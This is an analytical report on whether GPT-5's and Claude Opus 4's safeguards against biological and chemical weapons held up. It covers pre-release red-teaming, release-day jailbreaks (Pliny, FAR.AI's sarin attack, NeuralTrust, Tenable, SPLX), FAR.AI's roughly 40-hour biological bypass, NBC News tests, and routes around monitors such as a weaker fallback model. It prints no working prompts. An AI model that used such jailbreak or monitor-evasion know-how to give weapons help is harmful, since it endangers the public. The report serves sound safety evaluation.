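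OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers that it has since updated, describes what happens when an organisation repeatedly makes high-risk requests. The organisation first gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to GPT-5. Seven days may be enough for an attacker who needs only a few answers, though not for one who needs months of help. Developers do not have to use the labels that let OpenAI block a single user, and those who do must still stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

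### What outside testers found before release

OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of work on gpt-5-thinking by over 400 outside testers and experts. The trade publication CyberScoop quoted the same passage with a figure of more than 9,000 hours, so either OpenAI later changed the number or CyberScoop got it wrong. The total includes tests on violent attacks and other subjects as well as biology. OpenAI published hours for only two of its biological campaigns, which add up to about 460.

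| Testers | Target | Effort | Findings | Position at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 people with biosafety-relevant doctorates | ChatGPT agent | Hours not published | 179 submissions, 16 above OpenAI's internal risk thresholds | OpenAI had fixed all 16 or judged the content permissible |
| FAR.AI | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours over two weeks | Three attacks that beat some layers | Repairs not described |
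| UK AISI | ChatGPT agent and earlier prototypes | Four rounds | Seven universal attacks | OpenAI had patched all seven |
| 19 people with doctorates in biological fields | gpt-5-thinking, API | About 380 hours over ten days | 46 reports, three with practically useful content | OpenAI concluded that the monitor would have blocked those three |
| FAR.AI | gpt-5-thinking, API | 80 hours over one week | Several partial weaknesses and one possible bypass of the monitoring, with much poorer answers | OpenAI left some repairs until after release |
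| Gray Swan | gpt-5-thinking | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality reports | OpenAI concluded that the monitor would have blocked nearly all of those it checked |
| UK AISI | gpt-5-thinking and its safeguards | Part of joint work since May | Several attacks on the model, one of which beat every layer | OpenAI was still patching the one that beat every layer |

UK AISI first developed its seven attacks on an older model, o3, with an earlier set of safeguards. OpenAI patched the attacks but had only promised to send UK AISI the updated system when ChatGPT agent came out, so nobody outside the company had confirmed the fixes. Patching seven known attacks is also little evidence of how hard it would be to find another.

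The 19 specialists who attacked gpt-5-thinking spent about 127 hours for each useful report. This is the closest measure in OpenAI's evidence of how long a jailbreak takes, but it is rough because the testers discussed their discoveries in a shared chat channel and built on one another's work. If OpenAI is right about the monitor, a jailbreak actually takes longer.

Gray Swan, a company that organises contests in attacking AI models, collected far more attempts. About 1% of them produced a high-quality report. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups, examined ten from each, and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 and that the other two were not really harmful. But OpenAI was checking finished attacks, and a real attacker who was blocked by the monitor could rework an attack until it got through.

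FAR.AI considered ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested, and wrote in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that GPT-5's safeguards were stronger than o3's. It found no jailbreak of gpt-5-thinking that both evaded every layer of safeguards and produced high-quality answers, but it reported brittle components, some of which OpenAI planned to strengthen after the release. OpenAI wrote that its list of remaining risks included any weaknesses it had not addressed. That list contains only general problems, such as disagreements over policy and the difficulty of telling a developer from its customers, so a reader cannot tell which weaknesses remained unaddressed.

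UK AISI's attack that beat every layer is the most important result, because it shows that a full bypass of GPT-5's biological safeguards existed before the public had access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) later reported that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger during the collaboration, and that by the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques. The team had also found faults in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out unchecked, which OpenAI fixed. Such faults can defeat a good classifier because the text never reaches it.

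SecureBio mainly tested what the models could do. The gpt-5-thinking model refused every prompt in SecureBio's long-form evaluations and in its agent evaluations, which involve multi-step tasks with software tools. The helpful-only version attempted the same tasks and substantially outperformed experienced humans on the agent evaluations as a whole, so the refusals were holding back a real ability.

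However, the ordinary model seldom or never refused SecureBio's sets of standalone questions. It scored 41.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where human experts averaged 22.6%, and 53.7% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, where experts averaged 30.8%. The model therefore completely refused particular kinds of task, not expert biology in general. Those refusals were also responses to standard test prompts, which are much easier to handle correctly than jailbreaks.

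Tests by two other groups reveal little about GPT-5's biological safeguards. Microsoft's red team found that attacks tailored to the model over several messages occasionally worked but took a lot of effort. OpenAI did not report the team's biological results separately. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GPT-5's safeguards, but OpenAI did not publish CAISI's findings.

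### A one-hour quiz for novices

OpenAI also tried to measure whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards on, would help a beginner. It recruited people with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology, and gave them two one-hour quizzes. The questions were about producing anthrax, a bacterial agent, or abrin, a plant toxin. Participants could use search engines and other resources but no language model for one quiz, and could also use ChatGPT agent for the other.

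| Subject | Average score without ChatGPT agent | Average score with ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 | 50.5% ± 7.9 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 36.9% ± 9.7 |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it set at 0.6 standard deviations, and concluded there was none. The study could have missed a smaller benefit. The average score for abrin rose by almost six points, which is within the margin of error but would matter if it were real.

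OpenAI used this study to argue that people could not get far by asking for harmless-looking details one at a time. It repeated the argument for GPT-5, citing the same kind of test without describing a new one. This is weak support, because a one-hour quiz cannot show what a patient person could assemble over the weeks or months that OpenAI thought an attack would take. Neither topic tested was a respiratory virus, the case OpenAI had studied most closely, and abrin does not replicate.

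### What OpenAI would have counted as failure

OpenAI never explicitly defined failure, so readers have to infer a definition from its argument. A harmful answer from the model alone would not count, because the monitor exists to catch it. A single answer that got past the monitor would not count either, because OpenAI's enforcement claim allowed for such answers. OpenAI promised only to respond before they led to severe harm.

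A universal jailbreak comes closer to refuting OpenAI's claim. OpenAI called preventing them "the core area of focus" of its work, but acknowledged that someone might discover a new one after release. It accepted this risk because it thought finding one would be "challenging", that people who tried might lose their accounts, and that it would learn of public jailbreaks and fix them quickly. A universal jailbreak would therefore be consistent with the claim if it took enough work to find and OpenAI fixed it in time.

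OpenAI did not specify how much work or how much time. It made no forecast comparable to Anthropic's one day in every 5 to 10. The closest it came to publishing a repair time was for two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI said it fixed within one business day. Those flaws let an attacker take over a user's session and had nothing to do with biology.

Counting the days could show Anthropic's forecast to be wrong, but OpenAI could describe almost any jailbreak as challenging to find and almost any repair as rapid. OpenAI's policy does commit it to verify "reasonable evidence" that safeguards are not working as expected and to review whether they are still sufficient. A serious jailbreak should therefore lead to a review, but OpenAI set no deadline for one and did not say what would make it withdraw a model.

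The table applies this reading to results that an outsider might report.

| Result | Would it contradict the claim? |
|---|---|
| A universal biological jailbreak of gpt-5-thinking that beats every layer, keeps the answers detailed and takes an ordinary user a few hours to find | Yes. Finding one would not be challenging, and the user would probably have avoided a ban. |
| A published universal jailbreak for biology that still works weeks later | Yes. OpenAI relied on rapid repair. |
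| An account that obtains help with weaponisation for weeks without OpenAI noticing | Yes. This is what the enforcement claim rules out. |
| Traffic to gpt-5-thinking or gpt-5-thinking-mini that never reaches the monitors | Yes. OpenAI said that they covered all of it. |
| A novice who gets serious help from one short conversation, or from many harmless-looking answers | Yes, even without a jailbreak, because OpenAI considered both unlikely to lead to severe harm. |
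| Proof that gpt-5-main or gpt-5-thinking-nano has High capability | Yes. OpenAI described no biological monitoring for either. |
| A universal jailbreak for chemical weapons | It would contradict the headline claim, but would not test the biological monitors. |
| A harmful biological answer that the monitor blocks | No. |
| One biological answer that gets past every layer, using an attack that needs reworking for the next question | No, unless that answer is enough to cause severe harm. |
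| A jailbreak of gpt-5-main, gpt-5-main-mini or gpt-5-thinking-nano | No, provided that the model is below High capability. |
| Instructions for explosives, the subject of the first public claims about GPT-5 | No, whichever model gave them. |
| A universal jailbreak that specialists find with inside access and report privately, and that OpenAI then repairs | No. UK AISI had already found one before the release. |

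## What did outsiders get out of Claude Opus 4?

Two outsiders jailbroke Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, the day Anthropic released it, and both got help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had aimed its new classifiers at biological weapons, so neither result tested the main part of its claim. FAR.AI, one of the two, later also found a way past the biological protections. That finding matters much more for the claim, but FAR.AI has published few details.

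### The day of the release

Pliny, who has a reputation for jailbreaking new models soon after release, claimed to have jailbroken Claude Opus 4 on the first day. Accounts of the jailbreak describe it as being about chemical weapons, but they don't include how many questions it worked on, how long it took or whether anyone checked the answers. It could have been anything from a universal jailbreak to a single answer. Pliny also extracted the system prompt, the instructions Anthropic gives the model before a conversation starts, but this has no bearing on weapons safeguards.

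FAR.AI described its own attack on Claude Opus 4 in *FAR.AI 2025 Q2* (2025), a newsletter. Ian McKenzie, a research engineer there, developed the attack on release day and got detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin. The test took about six hours, but McKenzie drew on research that FAR.AI had already done for *STACK* (2025), a paper on attacking layered safeguards. Someone without that background would probably have needed longer.

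Commentators called this a universal jailbreak. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, reported that once the team had got past the classifier on users' messages, that classifier flagged none of the team's later questions. So the attack was reusable, but FAR.AI did not say in the newsletter how many questions it had asked or who had judged the answers.

To judge attacks in its 2026 comparison of AI models, FAR.AI checked whether the model had really complied, whether the answer served the attacker's purpose, and how many points it covered on a marking scheme written for that question, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Gleave. There are no comparable scores for the release-day attack. It may well have met FAR.AI's later standard for a universal jailbreak, but the published information is not enough to tell.

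The speed of both attacks also counts against one of Anthropic's supporting arguments. In its safeguards report, Anthropic expected public jailbreaks to be rare partly because few people would have a reason to look for one. The classifiers blocked only a narrow range of subjects, and customers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption. But Pliny and FAR.AI did not need a blocked project to motivate them, since some people attack a newly announced safeguard like Anthropic's because it is new.

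### Were the classifiers looking for chemical weapons?

According to a footnote in Anthropic's announcement, the new measures at first covered only biological weapons. Soon after the release, a commenter on a blog post about Claude Opus 4 quoted the footnote and pointed out that the attacks by Pliny and FAR.AI were out of scope because both concerned chemistry. The commenter, who called the safeguards "our strongest ASL-3 protections", probably worked at Anthropic.

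Gleave's description of the test partly supports this. The classifier on the model's answers intervened so rarely that the team at first thought there wasn't one. A classifier trained to recognise biological weapons would probably let most answers about nerve agents through. But it did occasionally block an answer, and the team also had to get past the classifier on users' messages.

The classifiers were therefore running during the attack and reacted to some of it. This may be because they had learned to recognise some chemistry in training, even though Anthropic was relying on them only for biology. In the main text of its announcement, Anthropic described the training examples as concerning CBRN weapons, without singling out biology.

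This also affects how to read FAR.AI's claim to have bypassed the ASL-3 protections. An appendix to the safeguards report shows that refusal training belongs to ASL-2, the baseline Anthropic already applied to earlier models. On chemical weapons, Claude Opus 4 mostly had this older protection, plus whatever the classifiers happened to catch. FAR.AI bypassed a system released under ASL-3, but on a subject that most of the new ASL-3 protections did not cover.

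### How FAR.AI missed the footnote

One reader wondered whether Anthropic had added the footnote after the jailbreaks to put them out of scope. The earliest archived copy of the announcement the reader could find already included the restriction, so they concluded that Anthropic must have made any edit fairly early on the Thursday of the release. Another commenter replied that the text had always been there. An edit in the first few hours is possible, but there is no evidence of one.

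The footnote was easy to miss because the main text gave the opposite impression. Anthropic wrote there that the new measures focused on preventing help with CBRN weapons, and cited sarin's chemical formula as an example of the simple facts it was not trying to block. A reader could reasonably infer that the classifiers would block full instructions for making sarin, which FAR.AI set out to get.

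The press also described the scope broadly. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* presented the ASL-3 measures as suited to a model that could help people obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In a later post on biological risk, Anthropic called biological weapons "a major initial focus" of its evaluations and safety measures, a weaker claim than the exclusive focus described in the footnote.

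FAR.AI was slow to correct the record. Its newsletter for the second quarter still presented the release-day attack as a bypass of the ASL-3 protections and did not mention the restriction to biology. FAR.AI must have finished the newsletter in June or later, because it describes a conference that ended on 1 June.

The misunderstanding lasted into 2026, when a commenter in an online discussion estimated that anyone could jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours' work, and linked to FAR.AI's original posts. Another participant objected that those posts were about a chemical weapon, which the footnote had excluded, and asked for evidence about biology. The first commenter had thought FAR.AI's result was such evidence, and had looked for a correction everywhere the result had appeared and found none.

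A member of the FAR.AI team then confirmed that the objection was right and apologised. They said the team had missed the footnote when writing its first posts and had not meant to mislead anyone. Anthropic's wording in the main text makes this easy to believe. But the correction came more than seven months after the original claim, in a discussion that few people who had seen the claim were likely to read.

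Gleave later told The Cognitive Revolution why developers protected biology first. He said that everyone had started there, that the industry's voluntary commitments focused on it, and that a safeguard takes about a year of refinement before it is ready for a commercial product. Safe questions are also easier to separate from dangerous ones in biology than in chemistry. International treaties openly list the main chemical weapons, so the sensitive knowledge is how to make them, and much of that knowledge is also useful to ordinary industry.

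These reasons make the restriction seem like a sensible way to prioritize the work rather than an excuse, but they do not show that Anthropic was right to regard chemical weapons as a small part of the risk.

Similar disputes are likely to recur because developers disagree about what their safeguards are for. Gleave recalled reporting what FAR.AI considered a serious universal jailbreak to one developer. The developer replied that fixing it was not on its roadmap. Another developer, he said, treated the same kind of finding as an emergency. He did not name either company in that remark.

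### What the chemical jailbreaks showed

Neither release-day result contradicts Anthropic's claim when it is read with the footnote. Anthropic had not promised that the classifiers would stop help with chemical weapons, and it had already acknowledged that refusal training was easy to get around. FAR.AI showed that this was still true of a new and more capable model.

The results matter more if judged against Anthropic's claim in the safeguards report that universal jailbreaks for CBRN information had become significantly harder to develop. A specialist needed less than a day for sarin, while the four people who beat every question in Anthropic's chemical weapons challenge had each needed at least 33 hours. The difference suggests that Claude Opus 4 was less well protected against chemical misuse than the prototype Anthropic had tested three months earlier. This would be expected if Anthropic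 had trained the prototype to block chemical weapons and the new classifiers to block biological ones.

Neither result would have counted towards Anthropic's forecast of how often public jailbreaks would be available, even if chemistry had been in scope. The forecast covers only jailbreaks that an ordinary web search would find. FAR.AI announced that it had a jailbreak but withheld details until Anthropic had had time to respond. Such an announcement may encourage some people to look for the weakness, but it doesn't give them a working jailbreak. It is unclear from the accounts whether anyone else could have copied Pliny's attack and got detailed answers.

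If FAR.AI had achieved the same thing with biology on the first day, Anthropic would have been in a much weaker position. It could still have argued that the task had become harder, since a jailbreak used to take minutes rather than six hours. But it would have had trouble presenting six hours' work as a significant obstacle to a project it expected to last weeks or months.

### The biological bypass

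The FAR.AI team member who apologised in 2026 also disclosed that the team had later found a way past the filters for biology. Finding it took "on the order of 40 person-hours", and the method could extract information in a range of settings. FAR.AI reported it to Anthropic, and the weakness had been patched by the time of the discussion.

FAR.AI's newsletters show roughly when this happened. FAR.AI wrote in its second-quarter newsletter that it had refined McKenzie's method to work in other domains and was discussing repairs with Anthropic. It did not name the domains, but biology was probably among them. It wrote in its third-quarter newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, from October 2025, that it had found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, including for CBRN risks, and had worked with both developers to mitigate them. If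 both newsletters refer to the biological bypass, FAR.AI found it between late May and October, and Anthropic probably repaired it in that period.

Anthropic's confirmation is known only through FAR.AI, which reported in an appendix to *STACK* that Anthropic and OpenAI had acknowledged that the answers were harmful and had fixed "some of the vulnerabilities". The acknowledgement means that FAR.AI was not the only judge of its own success. But it covers several findings across two companies' models, so it does not establish how good Claude Opus 4's biological answers were.

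The word "some" also seems to conflict with the later statement that the biological bypass had been patched, but both can be true if Anthropic fixed that bypass while other weaknesses remained open. The appendix does not identify which company left any weaknesses unrepaired, or explain why. Some may have needed a more fundamental change to the safeguards, which Anthropic had warned could take weeks or months.

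Anthropic expected repairs to make its system more robust over time, because training a classifier to resist one category of jailbreak can also help it resist quite different ones. FAR.AI's account doesn't show whether that happened here. The team member did not know how likely other weaknesses of this kind were.

Pliny may have found a way around the classifiers. When a participant in the 2026 discussion asked whether Pliny could do this, Pliny replied with what looked like a claim to have done it, though the participant was "not fully confident this counts". The apparent claim is hard to assess without knowing what the questions were about, how many there were, or whether anyone checked the answers.

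### Did the biological bypass contradict the claim?

This result was in scope because it concerned biology and got past the classifiers that Anthropic was relying on. The jailbreak was probably also universal in Anthropic's sense. However, Anthropic's definition of a highly effective universal jailbreak depends on what share of the biological questions the model answers and how much detail its answers lose compared with those of an unprotected model, and FAR.AI has not reported either.

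Even if the bypass fully met that definition, it would not by itself have refuted the claim. Anthropic had said in advance that it expected new jailbreaks. FAR.AI's bypass was apparently never public, so it did not count toward the days in the forecast. The team reported it privately and Anthropic fixed it, which is how Anthropic had intended the system to work.

The 40 hours are also some evidence that the biological classifiers made a difference. The same organisation attacked the same model twice, and needed about six hours for chemistry and about 40 for biology. This is the closest thing in the public record to a measurement of how much the classifiers slowed a real attacker.

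The comparison is crude. The second attack built on the first, so starting from nothing might have taken longer than 40 hours. But the team was now looking for a method that worked in many settings, which is harder than getting instructions for one nerve agent. It is also unclear whether the six hours were the time of one person or of several working together. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain all of an effect this large.

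The speed of the repair is a greater concern for Anthropic. The company had said it could often fix a weakness within 1 to 10 days. FAR.AI has not published the date it reported the bypass or the date of the repair. When it wrote the second-quarter newsletter, it had already extended its attack to other domains and was still discussing repairs, so at least some repairs were not immediate. Nobody outside the two organisations can tell whether the biological repair took days or months.

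There is also no sign that Anthropic noticed the attack by itself. It had planned to detect jailbreaks through its own monitoring as well as reports from outsiders, but according to FAR.AI, the repair came in response to FAR.AI's report. An attacker would not have reported anything. Anthropic was counting on bounty hunters and other testers to find weaknesses before attackers did, as FAR.AI apparently did here, but one case is not enough to establish how often testers find them first.

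Participants in the 2026 discussion disagreed about how much a delay of this size helps. One thought that even ten hours' work would barely inconvenience anyone serious about building a biological weapon. That objection still partly applies to forty hours, which is about 8% of three months' full-time work. Another replied that searching for a jailbreak requires sending many suspicious messages, which gives the developer more chances to catch the person. On that view, the number of hours understates the obstacle if the monitoring works.

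Most would-be attackers also lack FAR.AI's skills, and a novice might need far more than 40 hours or might never succeed. The bypass came closest to contradicting the part of Anthropic's policy that required attackers with realistic resources to be "highly unlikely" to extract dangerous information consistently. A week of one specialist's time is not a large resource, but whether it is a realistic one depends on how many people with that skill would help build a weapon, which can't be learned from a jailbreak.

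The result is consistent with what Anthropic claimed, but it should lower confidence in how much protection the classifiers gave. Anthropic's strongest publicity had been that thousands of hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak, but one experienced team needed only about a working week to jailbreak the product itself.

### Forty hours and fifty hours

FAR.AI's figure measures something different from the average time in Anthropic's public challenge, which was 50 hours, with a minimum of 33. FAR.AI's figure falls between the two, very close to the average, but this doesn't show that Claude Opus 4 was about as hard to jailbreak as the system in the challenge.

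| | Anthropic's challenge | FAR.AI's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical weapons | Biology |
| Classifiers | An earlier version, never used in the product | Those protecting Claude Opus 4 |
| What the figure counts | Average hours for each person who succeeded | Total hours for one team |
| Number of successes | Four people | One method |
| Goal | Passing answers to eight set questions | A general method, number of questions not reported |
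| Help with judging answers | An automated grader | None reported |
| Precision | An estimate by Anthropic | A rough recollection months later |

Some of these differences make FAR.AI's task look easier than the challenge. Anthropic had warned that the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 might be less robust than the earlier ones. FAR.AI had also already researched layered safeguards and carried out its release-day attack, and the 40 hours probably exclude much of that work. Participants in the challenge had to pass every question.

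Other differences would have made FAR.AI's task harder. Participants in the challenge had a grader and a fixed target, while FAR.AI apparently had to judge the answers for itself. It was also testing a live product, so Anthropic could have updated the classifiers or banned an account during the tests.

The largest difference comes from whether people who failed are counted. The average of 50 hours covers only the four people who succeeded. Dividing the challenge's total of about 3,700 hours by four gives about 925 hours per success. Nobody can calculate the same figure for Claude Opus 4, because nobody knows how many other people attacked its biological safeguards and gave up. FAR.AI's 40 hours is the time one successful team spent, and the time per success could be many times higher if everyone who tried were counted.

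In both cases, skilled people needed roughly a working week, which is longer than the minutes that were enough before classifiers but shorter than the months that would have stopped almost anybody. A finer comparison needs tests run under the same conditions. FAR.AI later attempted this by attacking four developers' models in the same way and estimating the cost in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, for less than an estimated $14,000.

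## What did security firms and journalists get out of GPT-5?

Three companies reported that they had jailbroken GPT-5 within about a day of its release on 7 August 2025. Two got instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, and the third reported getting instructions for building a bomb. None of the three reported a test on biology, so their results are little help in judging the biological safeguards that OpenAI had called sufficient. In October, American journalists published tests that covered biological weapons. GPT-5 refused every time, but a smaller model that ChatGPT uses as a fallback complied about half the time.

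### Three jailbreaks within a day

NeuralTrust, a startup that sells security products for AI systems, got the instructions it wanted after three messages, according to SC Media. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* quotes the target model's name as gpt-5-chat. The name suggests gpt-5-main, the fast model that handles most ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had described no biological monitoring for that model. NeuralTrust withheld the operational details, according to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5*, so outsiders could not check whether the answer was a real set of instructions. Press reports don't state which interface NeuralTrust used or how many attempts failed.

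The cybersecurity company Tenable (2025) used four questions to get instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, and it published screenshots of the conversation. It called its target both "GPT-5" and "ChatGPT-5", so it probably used ChatGPT, where OpenAI's system chooses a model for each message. Tenable did not say which model replied. Its own researchers judged the result, but the screenshots gave readers more evidence to check than NeuralTrust had. Tenable called the device an explosive, though it is an incendiary weapon.

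The third company was SPLX, another AI security startup. For *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios with its own testing tool and scored the results itself. It identified the model only as "GPT-5". Some tests used no system prompt, which implies that SPLX used the API, because ChatGPT supplies its own system prompt.

SPLX published a request for bomb-making instructions as its example of a successful attack. SecurityWeek quoted the opening lines of the reply, in which GPT-5 agrees to answer. Those lines show that the refusal training failed, but not that GPT-5 went on to give correct instructions.

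The successful jailbreaks took three or four messages, but that count leaves out the work of finding them. NeuralTrust had introduced its method in June and used it on another company's model in July, so it had done most of that work before it tested GPT-5. Neither NeuralTrust nor Tenable reported how often the same approach failed.

Successes like these were likely, given OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI measured a 5.2% failure rate for gpt-5-main on violent requests. At that rate, someone who tried 20 prompts would have about two chances in three of at least one success, assuming the attempts were independent. At gpt-5-thinking's 0.1%, the chance would be about 2%. A success against the reasoning model would therefore be more surprising, but neither Tenable nor SPLX published enough to show which model it had reached.

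A petrol bomb was also the wrong subject for testing the new protections, because the monitor checks only conversations about biology. NeuralTrust concluded that filters that judge each message in isolation are inadequate. That may be a fair criticism of some products, but OpenAI's biological monitor checks the model's answers as well as the user's messages.

The effort needed to find a jailbreak can depend heavily on the subject. Xander Davies of UK AISI said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), that finding one took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The summary of the talk does not tie those times to a particular model, so they should not be applied directly to GPT-5. But they show why a quick jailbreak for a petrol bomb is poor evidence that a biological jailbreak would be quick too.

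### What SPLX's percentages measured

The most widely repeated numbers came from SPLX, which scored GPT-5 at 55% and the older GPT-4o at 97%. Those are overall scores for one of three configurations. SPLX tested the models with no system prompt, with a basic prompt containing generic safety instructions, and with a "hardened" prompt that it produced using a tool it sells.

The table gives the scores out of 100, rounded to whole numbers. Higher is better.

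| Configuration | Model | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | GPT-5 | 11 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| No system prompt | GPT-4o | 29 | 82 | 20 | 0 |
| Basic prompt | GPT-5 | 57 | 43 | 57 | 43 |
| Basic prompt | GPT-4o | 81 | 52 | 95 | 72 |
| Hardened prompt | GPT-5 | 55 | 55 | 52 | 67 |
| Hardened prompt | GPT-4o | 97 | 94 | 98 | 99 |

"Security" covers jailbreaks, attempts to plant instructions in material that the model reads, and access to sensitive data. "Safety" covers harmful content and potential for misuse. "Business alignment" covers whether a company's chatbot refuses unrelated tasks, keeps data private and avoids promoting competitors. SPLX also scored hallucination and trustworthiness, and GPT-5 got full marks on both with either prompt. SPLX published no separate score for biology.

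SPLX's remark that GPT-5 was "nearly unusable for enterprise out of the box" referred to the model with no system prompt. CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) called this the default version, but it is not what people get when they open ChatGPT, and a business building a chatbot would normally write a system prompt. The business score means especially little here, because it measures whether the model keeps to its job and the model had not been told what its job was. GPT-4o scored zero on the same measure.

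The hardened scores show how well SPLX's tool worked with each model, which is not quite the same as how safe the model is. The tool raised GPT-4o's overall score from 81 to 97 but lowered GPT-5's from 57 to 55. SPLX may have developed the tool on older models, in which case it would suit their weaknesses better. Customers who wanted to use the tool with GPT-5 would need to know that it had not raised the model's score, but OpenAI's safeguards did not depend on the tool.

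But business criteria do not explain the gap between the two models. On safety alone, GPT-5 scored 52 with the hardened prompt and GPT-4o scored 98. Safety also seems to account for most of the overall score, because GPT-5's overall score fell with the hardened prompt even though its security and business scores rose. If the overall score is a weighted average, these changes imply that safety counts for more than twice as much as security and business together. SPLX did not explain the weights.

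Some of the results are hard to explain. GPT-4o's security score fell from 82 to 52 when SPLX added basic safety instructions, which should have raised it. SPLX did not explain the drop or give margins of error.

In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, gpt-5-main and GPT-4o scored within one percentage point of each other in all four categories of request. The tests used StrongReject, an academic benchmark built on known jailbreaks, so a model could do well on it and still fail against unfamiliar attacks. Ante Gojsalic, SPLX's chief technology officer, told CyberScoop that OpenAI and Microsoft had probably run a narrow set of tests with little relevance to industry. That could explain some of the disagreement between OpenAI's results and SPLX's. The two companies may also have tested different GPT-5 models, since SPLX did not specify which one it used.

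United Nations University soon presented the 55% and 97% out of context as measures of safety. It suggested that greater reasoning ability can widen the gap between what a model can do and how well its developer can control it. Two models cannot establish such a trend, particularly when one of the scores depends on how well a commercial prompt suits the model. Davies reported only a weak relationship between capability and resistance to jailbreaks across the models that UK AISI had tested, with capability scores accounting for about 10% of the variation.

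### What the companies were selling

NeuralTrust, SPLX and Tenable all sell AI security products. In its report, SPLX recommends its prompt-hardening tool and its software for blocking unsafe answers, and ends by offering a free scan. Tenable ends with an advertisement for a product that shows companies which AI tools their employees use.

Tenable's screenshots are evidence of a jailbreak whatever the company's motives, and OpenAI's own tests had already shown that jailbreaks sometimes worked. Commercial interest matters more when judging which tests the firms chose and how they worded their conclusions. SPLX measured business alignment because its customers run chatbots, and it sells the remedy for the problem that "nearly unusable" describes. A petrol bomb is also a convenient test subject because readers understand at once that the model should have refused. SecurityWeek called it a common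 way to prove a jailbreak.

OpenAI had a commercial interest too, of course. It wanted businesses to buy GPT-5, and its own test results supported the launch.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not dispute the findings in its public replies. A spokesperson told SC Media that developing its models safely was important to the company, and that it was continually improving its safeguards against jailbreaks. The spokesperson also said GPT-5 had undergone about 5,000 hours of red-teaming. When CyberScoop asked about SPLX's results, OpenAI pointed to its tests with StrongReject.

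Neither reply announced a fix. Tenable wrote that OpenAI had said it was "implementing fixes", but gave no details. That remark follows a list of other researchers' and users' complaints about GPT-5, including hallucinations, so it may not have been about Tenable's jailbreak.

The 5,000 hours of testing are a weak answer to these reports. OpenAI described the figure in two ways on the day of the release. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) gives it in a passage on biological risk that names CAISI and UK AISI as testing partners, while OpenAI's safety document includes work on violent attacks and other subjects in the total. In both descriptions, the testing was meant to assess gpt-5-thinking. If NeuralTrust attacked the fast model, as the name gpt-5-chat suggests, testers had spent most of the hours OpenAI cited on a different model.

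As part of that testing, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement to see whether gpt-5-thinking would help plan violent attacks, including by making weapons. They compared its answers with those of the older o3 without knowing which model was which, and judged gpt-5-thinking safer 65% of the time. OpenAI attributed this partly to the level of detail in the answers. The result shows an improvement over o3, but not how often either model gave dangerous help.

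OpenAI had a better defence, that its sufficiency claim concerned biological and chemical weapons, but did not use it in either reply. Using it would have drawn attention to how narrow its strongest protections were.

### NBC News asks about biological weapons

NBC News reporters tried one simple jailbreak on several of OpenAI's models (*ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions*, 2025). They asked about explosives and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and got hundreds of answers containing instructions. Abdullahi (2025) summarised the results on 10 October in *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions*.

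| Model | How people can use it | How often the jailbreak worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Main model in ChatGPT | 0 of 20 tests |
| gpt-5-mini | ChatGPT, after a user reaches a limit | 49% |
| o4-mini | Older model, then still available in ChatGPT | 93% |
| oss-20b and oss-120b | Free to download | 243 of 250 tests, or 97.2% |

GPT-5's refusals are encouraging, but 20 tests is a small sample. A model that failed one time in ten would still have about a 12% chance of refusing all 20. The result makes it very unlikely that GPT-5 was as vulnerable to this jailbreak as gpt-5-mini, but it doesn't show how well GPT-5 would have resisted an attacker who changed the prompt after each refusal. Before the release, UK AISI had already found an attack that beat every layer. NBC News did not report whether the model itself refused or a monitor blocked the answer.

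The percentages cover more than biology, and NBC News did not break them down by subject. Its examples of questions that would normally trigger a refusal included one about defrauding a bank. The reporters appear to have decided for themselves whether an answer counted. They asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, to review ten answers about biological weapons, but all ten came from oss-120b. She thought the answers were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions.

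The reporters tried the same jailbreak on Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and xAI's Grok with questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and all four declined to answer. Not every developer's models therefore had this weakness. The test does not fairly rank their safeguards, because a different jailbreak might have worked on one of these models and failed on OpenAI's.

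The two oss models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them without OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI can't see what these users ask or ban them for it. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than models that developers keep on their own servers. The failure of the two oss models is serious, but it has no bearing on whether the protections around GPT-5 worked.

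### The model behind the model

The result for gpt-5-mini matters because ChatGPT automatically switched users to a smaller model when they reached their message limit. According to NBC News, the limit was 10 messages in five hours for free users and 160 in three hours for Plus subscribers. Someone who wanted forbidden help could therefore reach an easier target through ordinary use, without defeating the main model. OpenAI expected a biological attacker to need a model's help for weeks or months, and anyone using a free account for that long would probably get much of that help from the smaller model.

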